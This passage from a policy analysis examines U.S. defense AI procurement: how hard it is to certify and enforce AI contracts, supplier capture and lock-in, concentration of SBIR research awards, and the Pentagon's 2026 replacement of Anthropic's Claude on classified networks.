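The method of checking carries over to AI much less well. An assessor can check whether a computer locks after ten idle minutes by waiting ten minutes, and every competent assessor will get the same answer. For software that misses one vehicle in ten on average, results vary from test to test. In about 95 percent of tests on 100 vehicles, it would miss between 5 and 16, so two honest testers could disagree about whether it meets a 10 percent limit. The security list is also nearly the same for every company,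 while a fair test of AI depends on the job, the terrain and the enemy.

A three-year certificate is also harder to defend for AI models than for security settings, which normally stay the same until somebody changes them. A supplier that updates its model four times a year would ship 12 versions in that period, and the certificate would describe only the first. The autonomy directive requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but nobody outside the department can tell how often programs run them.

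A checklist can cover some of the practices around the model. An assessor can confirm that the company logs versions, stores test data where its developers cannot reach it, reruns the agreed tests before each release and reports failures. These checks are worth having, since a company that fails them probably doesn't know how good its product is. But officials may then treat the certificate as evidence of accuracy, even though a company can keep excellent records of software that fails to detect trucks. Small firms would also have to pay for the paperwork whether or not their software was accurate.

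### Breaches by the government

The False Claims Act rewards an employee who reveals that a supplier cheated the government, but no matching law pays an officer who reveals that the government used an AI model in a way the contract forbids. The supplier often can't see such a violation, and its agreement may give it little remedy if it does.

Most of the documented government failures are less dramatic. An Inspector General audit reported by MeriTalk found that the AI office, which is supposed to set the department's standards, did not apply several required controls to the connections between its Advana data platform and the systems that feed it. Advana collects data from 437 systems. The DoD Inspector General's audit of consortium agreements found that contracting staff relied on the consortium managers to vet members before they received sensitive information. The Marine Corps awarded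 one agreement without competition although its own market research had found enough qualified companies.

Government staff can also leave the standard out of a contract or define it poorly, which lets the supplier deliver almost anything and still comply. An earlier audit, summarized in the DoD Inspector General's Maven evaluation, covered 14 contracts for information technology services worth $61 million at the agency that administers defense contracts. Officials had awarded 11 of them improperly and bought $56.4 million of services under statements of work that were poorly defined or did not exist.

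An official who uses a lawful waiver breaks no rule, so a fair record of compliance would have to count waivers separately. For example, a department that tested 60 of 100 systems and lawfully waived the test for the other 40 could truthfully report full compliance.

### What enforcement would take

The buyer needs a right to inspect the contractor's suppliers as well as the contractor. MORSECORP's email problem, for example, lay with an outside host. Firms that sell targeting software often adapt a model from another developer, and an army that can inspect only the seller may never learn that the developer has changed the model.

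It also needs people who understand what they are inspecting. On Maven, the head of the project team served as technical monitor for all five agreements. The Army official who supervised the agreements told the evaluators that he had to spend a great deal of time on them because few people in the department understood how AI development works. If a typical AI contract took one day a week of a specialist's time, an office with 250 such contracts would need 50 specialists, plus enough staff to cover leave and resignations.

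According to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the department's acquisition workforce just as the January memo calls for it to use more judgment. There seems to be no public count of how many of those who left handled AI contracts. With fewer rules to apply, routine purchases may need fewer people, but deciding which protections an unusual agreement can do without takes more skill than following a standard clause.

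Independent testers are stretched as well. By February 2026, the Pentagon's operational test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to GAO findings reported in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight. The military services may be testing the other 95 or so well, but they have an interest in fielding the products.

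Payment is the easiest of these to write into a contract. Suppose the vehicle software fails in forests and a fix would cost the company $600,000. If the army has held back $200,000 until the software passes, the company loses less by giving up that money than by fixing the software, unless it hopes for a larger order. If the army has held back $1 million, the company will pay for the fix. The program office therefore has to be able to estimate the cost of likely repairs to decide how much to hold back.

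Finally, officials have to be willing to end a program or contract. The department has canceled troubled programs, including the GPS control software and the howitzer, although often after spending a great deal on them. Its harshest public action against an AI supplier was over the limits Anthropic placed on the use of its model. There appears to be no public case of it ending an AI contract because a model failed a test that the contract required. That may be because the models pass, because officials fix problems quietly, or because few contracts contain such a test. A brigade that wants to be able to switch off its vehicle-detection software also has to keep enough analysts who can watch the video themselves.

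## Do suppliers come to control the programs that buy from them?

Officials sometimes keep paying for a product that does not work well. One possible reason is program capture, in which a program's choices serve its suppliers or its own staff more than the military need it was created to meet. Suppose analysts have stopped using the vehicle-recognition software, but the army renews it every year because the program manager would lose her budget if it ended, and the company helps her write the funding request. This is program capture even though nobody has taken a bribe and the army could buy a rival product next month.

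Lock-in differs from supplier control because an army can be locked in to software that serves it well. The army would prefer a cheaper or better supplier, but switching costs too much. A company that wins five contracts in a row because its software finds the most trucks each time is getting repeat business. Corruption means breaking the law for private gain. For example, Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, negotiated a tanker deal with Boeing while arranging a job there, and a court sentenced her to nine months in prison in 2004.

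Capture is the hardest of these to prove, because officials can give a respectable reason for almost every decision. Four signs can be checked.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements that match one product | Only one product is good enough | Drop each condition in turn and count the products that then qualify |
| Awards without rivals | One company has the factory or the data | Whether officials looked for others |
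| Staff moving between buyer and seller | Few people understand both war and AI | Whether they took part in decisions about the company |
| Funding despite poor results | New technology often fails before it works | What officials changed after each failure |

One sign is weak evidence, but several together can be strong. Suppose one program in ten is captured, and each sign appears in 60 percent of captured programs and 20 percent of the others (invented figures). A program with one sign has a 25 percent chance of being captured. If the signs are independent, the chance is 50 percent with two signs and 75 percent with three.

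### Who suggests the requirement

Companies sometimes supply AI that agencies didn't ask for. GAO's review of 13 AI purchases describes how the General Services Administration bought software for tracking equipment maintenance and also got a customer service chatbot, which the vendor had offered as an extra. Agencies get new features quickly this way, but GAO warns that buying without AI-specific terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and of drift. The chatbot may have been useful, so the case shows only that a supplier can create demand. The Army turned down a similar offer of targeting software for its XM-30 vehicle because of the price.

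A requirement shaped to favor one supplier would probably look like a technical detail. Suppose the army asks for 90 percent detection, offline operation and alerts in a particular file format. Two companies meet the first two conditions, but only one uses the format. If an official drops the format condition, the second company can compete again, and someone has to explain why the army required that format.

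Companies also try to change the rules for everyone. Palantir went to court to make the Army consider commercial products, and one of its employees publishes a scorecard to urge the department to buy more of them. In 2025 Hegseth and Trump made commercial products the first choice. Palantir got the policy it wanted, but GAO and the budget commission had been describing the obstacles to commercial firms for years, so the order could have come without the company. Lawfare reported that a 2025 draft of the annual defense bill would roll back the disclosures that help the department understand what products cost. Contractors' influence on that draft is similarly hard to establish, because officials who wanted faster purchases also stood to gain.

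### Work that outsiders cannot see

The three military departments paid $97 billion in fiscal 2025 to companies that won nearly all their business without competition. Much of that probably went to the sole makers of particular ships or aircraft, for which a competition would be pointless. AI software usually has several possible makers, so an AI contract awarded without competition is more suspicious.

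Consortia are harder to judge. A consortium manager generally sends requests for proposals to its members, so a company that has not joined may never learn about the work. Audits by the Inspector General and GAO also found that the department's records do not reliably show which company did which project, so an outsider could not tell from the federal database whether a few members received most of a consortium's money.

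The managers have a financial interest of their own. Between fiscal 2021 and 2024 they received $24.5 billion and passed most of it on. If they kept 3 percent, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would have earned about $735 million, and more whenever officials sent more work through them. Neither audit established that managers favored particular members, and the records are too poor to confirm it or rule it out.

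### People who change sides

GAO counted about 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials working at 14 large defense contractors in 2019, an average of more than 120 per company. The count does not show whether hiring them changed any contract.

*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) came closer to measuring an effect. It covers Senate-confirmed appointments to the Defense Department under six administrations. Share prices rose at companies whose people were appointed and at companies that hired former officials. Politically connected companies also tended to get larger contracts. Investors evidently value such people, but that may be because a former general knows what soldiers need. The study also came out before most of today's AI suppliers sold anything to the military.

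Executives at AI companies can now serve as military officers while keeping their company jobs. In June 2025 the Army made Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and three other technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels who would advise it on technology. This gives the Army expertise it could hardly hire at military pay, but the advice comes from people whose companies sell to it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much that advice influences later requirements.

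### Firms that live on research awards

The best data on repeat winners come from the SBIR program. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024) identified 22 firms that each won at least 50 Phase II awards between fiscal 2011 and 2020. They were 0.3 percent of the 6,865 winners but received 11 percent of the awards, an average of 103 each. The Department of Defense made three-quarters of the awards to these firms, which won 17 percent of all the department's Phase II awards.

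The 22 firms performed about the same as other winners or worse on GAO's measures of progress toward the program's goals, including sales. Critics call such firms "SBIR mills", but the label is easy to apply too broadly because winning more than once is normal. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Strengthening the Economic Promise of SBIR and STTR* cites an analysis in which 58.5 percent of Phase I awards from 2009 to 2019 went to firms that won two or more.

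Some firms that repeatedly win awards do useful research. Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) quotes the National Academies' view that a firm may win often because it has spent many years learning an agency's needs and can meet them when few others can. A conductive coating for a stealth aircraft may have one customer and tiny sales, yet be worth far more to the Air Force than it cost. Another firm may be struggling to sell because its technology is unusually ambitious, and a third may have made winning awards its business. Sales figures alone cannot distinguish these three kinds of firm. Physical Sciences, Inc., a Massachusetts research company that wins awards frequently, publicly praised GAO's report as thorough (Physical Sciences, Inc., 2024).

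GAO found that repeat winners are concentrated at agencies that have specific research needs and do not cap awards per firm. This fits the Air Force evidence that winning a conventional award leads mainly to more SBIR awards. The laboratories may be causing firms' dependence on these awards by asking for products that nobody has a budget to buy. The program would then be captured in the sense that it serves its participants, even if every competition were fair.

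Fraud is a separate problem. Investigators can pursue a firm that lies about its staff or charges twice for the same research, but not one that honestly delivers a report nobody needs. GAO analyzed 37 fraud schemes in the small-business programs, which led to about $34.7 million in civil settlements.

### Limits that start in fiscal 2027

Congress tried to control repeat winners in 2022 by setting higher performance standards for them. Firms that fail may still receive up to 20 new Phase I and direct-to-Phase-II awards a year from each agency. Six failed in fiscal 2023, and GAO expected the limit to affect few of them because they usually win fewer awards than that.

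Senator Ernst's much stricter reform bill would have excluded any firm that had already received more than $75 million from the programs and limited each firm to 25 proposals a year to each agency. Senator Markey objected that limiting awards would "place a limit on the best ideas". According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2026), earlier proposals would have automatically removed more than 50 firms in 20 states, while the compromise removes none. Firms spread over 20 states can lobby many senators, but the outcome does not prove that lobbying decided it.

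The 2026 law instead makes each agency limit the number of proposals a firm may submit, starting in fiscal 2027, which began in October. The agency can set the limit per year, per solicitation or per topic, according to the Congressional Research Service. If an agency publishes 300 topics in a year, a limit of two proposals per topic would let a firm submit 600, while a limit of 25 per year would make it choose its best ideas. Agencies can also waive the limit for urgent needs on up to 5 percent of topics, or 15 in this example, according to IEDC's *Federal Policy Update* (2026).

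The Small Business Administration, which oversees the program, has proposed a rule for firms with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years, according to an article by Jerry Coughter for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. These firms would need to get at least 33 percent of their revenue from outside Phases I and II, rising to 50 percent in fiscal 2028. A firm with $10 million a year in Phase I and II awards would need about $5 million of other income at first and then $10 million. Firms that fall short could not apply for new Phase I awards for a year. The agency scheduled the rule for November 15, 2026. Only 27 firms won more than 25 Phase II awards from 2021 through 2025, and nobody has published how many of them would fall short.

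The rule counts Phase III contracts and other government work as outside income, which is fair to firms whose only customer is the military. However, a laboratory could help a favored firm pass by giving it a Phase III contract without competition. The rule therefore measures dependence on SBIR money better than it measures capture.

### Removing Claude

The replacement of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 is the best recent test of lock-in because the department had to remove the model within six months after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

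Claude was the first AI model on the department's classified networks, and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run there. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and could not launch a weapon. Staff used it to summarize intelligence and search large datasets, and wrote code with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir's Maven Smart System contained prompts and chains of automated tasks built with Claude Code. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

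Estimates of how long it would take to replace Anthropic's models varied widely because people were describing different tasks. A source close to Palantir said swapping the models themselves was simple. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that just starting the transition for operations in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

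Some staff did not want to switch. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change and still building workflows with Claude. An official said people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten firms backed by a single investor were replacing Claude for defense work within days.

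On September 10, Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, that Maven had finished moving "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Sankar said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Users building applications could now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

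The move took a little over six months, much less than the longest estimate. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to call it easy, since Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells the platform. The people who complained in March had a reason to call it hard, because they liked the tool they were losing. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Nobody has published the cost, or a comparison of errors before and after. The department may also have shortened its security reviews, in which case it saved some of the time by taking more risk.

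One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's chatbot platform, which offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models themselves.

The department depended somewhat on Anthropic, but not enough to give the company control over the program. It could remove Anthropic despite the inconvenience because rival models were good enough, Palantir's platform could accept them, and Hegseth was willing to make his staff less productive for a while. An office manager without such political backing might have kept Claude for years.

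### Owning the data and the connections

Michael concluded that relying on one model, whichever company made it, had been a mistake. Having several models on the same system helps only if the buyer also owns what people have built around them.

Suppose the army could switch its vehicle-recognition software to an equally good rival, at these costs:

| Task | Cost with no special rights | Cost if the army owns the data and interface |
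| --- | --- | --- |
| Relabel footage and convert records | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Rebuild the connection to the army's digital map | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Test and certify the new product | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Retrain analysts | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1.2 million | $600,000 |

Over a three-year contract, the present supplier can charge up to $400,000 a year more than the rival before switching would save the army money. If the army has the data and a documented interface, that falls to $200,000. The army should therefore be willing to pay up to $600,000 for the rights to both when it signs the first contract, while several companies are still competing for it.

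The White House told agencies in 2025 guidance to seek data and model portability and to include contract terms on vendor lock-in. GAO still found that protecting government data and intellectual property was a problem at all five agencies it interviewed. A senior official at the General Services Administration compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to one that could lose its lead as AltaVista did.

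A buyer usually cannot get the inner workings of a large commercial model, but it can own the prompts, the workflows, the record of users' corrections and a private test set. Kahn worried that users who have learned one model's usual mistakes may keep checking for them after a switch, while the new model makes different ones. The test set would also help with this, because officials could run the same 2,000 questions through both models and tell users how the errors differ.

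None of this helps much if the company that runs the platform also controls the interface. A rival model could replace Claude inside Maven because Palantir connected it. A company replacing Palantir would have to reconnect the intelligence sources, the maps and the links to weapons, and persuade tens of thousands of users to learn a new program.

### Buying blind

In *Buying Blind*, which she summarizes for Washington Technology, Jessica Tillipman argues that current buying methods will make dependence on suppliers worse and invite corruption. Agencies that buy AI as an ordinary commercial product start from the seller's terms. Many get AI as an upgrade to software they already license, so they would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the AI terms. Others order through a government-wide schedule whose terms they cannot easily alter. These agencies end up without good audit rights,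 information about the system or protection against lock-in.

An official who cannot inspect a product has to trust the seller's account, which makes false claims and favoritism easier to hide. According to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, this danger grows as leaders gain power to waive rules while the department loses the staff who would notice misuse. Tillipman also thinks the punishment of Anthropic will lead other companies to accept whatever terms the government offers, including terms that protect neither side.

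Her account of lock-in follows almost directly from how the contracts work. The corruption argument is a forecast, and it is hard to test. If audits become rarer, officials will probably find fewer cases whether or not wrongdoing increases, so a low count would not be reassuring. The older system is also a poor baseline, since Druyun abused her office under traditional rules and the SBIR schemes took place in a program with plenty of paperwork. Flexible agreements can include strong audit rights, but only if someone asks for them.

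### Have new suppliers replaced the old ones?

There is good evidence that established suppliers don't control everything. Anduril and General Atomics beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, and Palantir beat Raytheon to the first order for the Army's intelligence software. The Pentagon canceled its GPS control software and the long-range howitzer, and the satellite imagery agency now tests products from several companies before it makes larger purchases for Maven. After Claude's removal, generals and investors started calling small defense AI firms (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). The chatbot platform GenAI.mil, which had offered Google's Gemini, added Grok and ChatGPT on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

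Changing the supplier does not always reopen the competition. The Army's headset agreement was transferred from Microsoft to Anduril, so no third company could bid for it. Cancellations can also come very late. The Space Force spent $7 billion on the GPS software before canceling it. That is consistent with a program that served its contractor and its own staff for too long, but optimism and the fear of admitting failure would also explain it.

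The older contractors still receive far more total spending than the investor-backed newcomers. Within SBIR, awards may be shifting from research shops to firms with investors. GAO's *Small Business Innovation Research* (2024) found that awards to firms mostly owned by investment funds appeared to rise substantially from fiscal 2021, largely because of the Air Force. The new breakthrough awards, which require matching money, will probably add to this shift.

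Power over AI itself has spread among model makers, because the department has shown that it can replace one, while power has become more concentrated among the companies that connect models to military data. Palantir lost a major component of Maven in 2026 but kept the program, which became a program of record that year under Feinberg's order. According to Lawfare, the Army announced in 2025 that it could buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software. That amount is a ceiling, and many users are satisfied with Palantir's products, so this is evidence of growing lock-in but not, so far, of capture.

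Palantir's current Maven contract runs until 2029. If the department wants a real competition when it ends, it has to secure the workflows, data and interfaces well in advance and give at least one rival enough work on the live system to learn how it operates. If only Palantir can connect to all the sources, it would win even with fair scoring.
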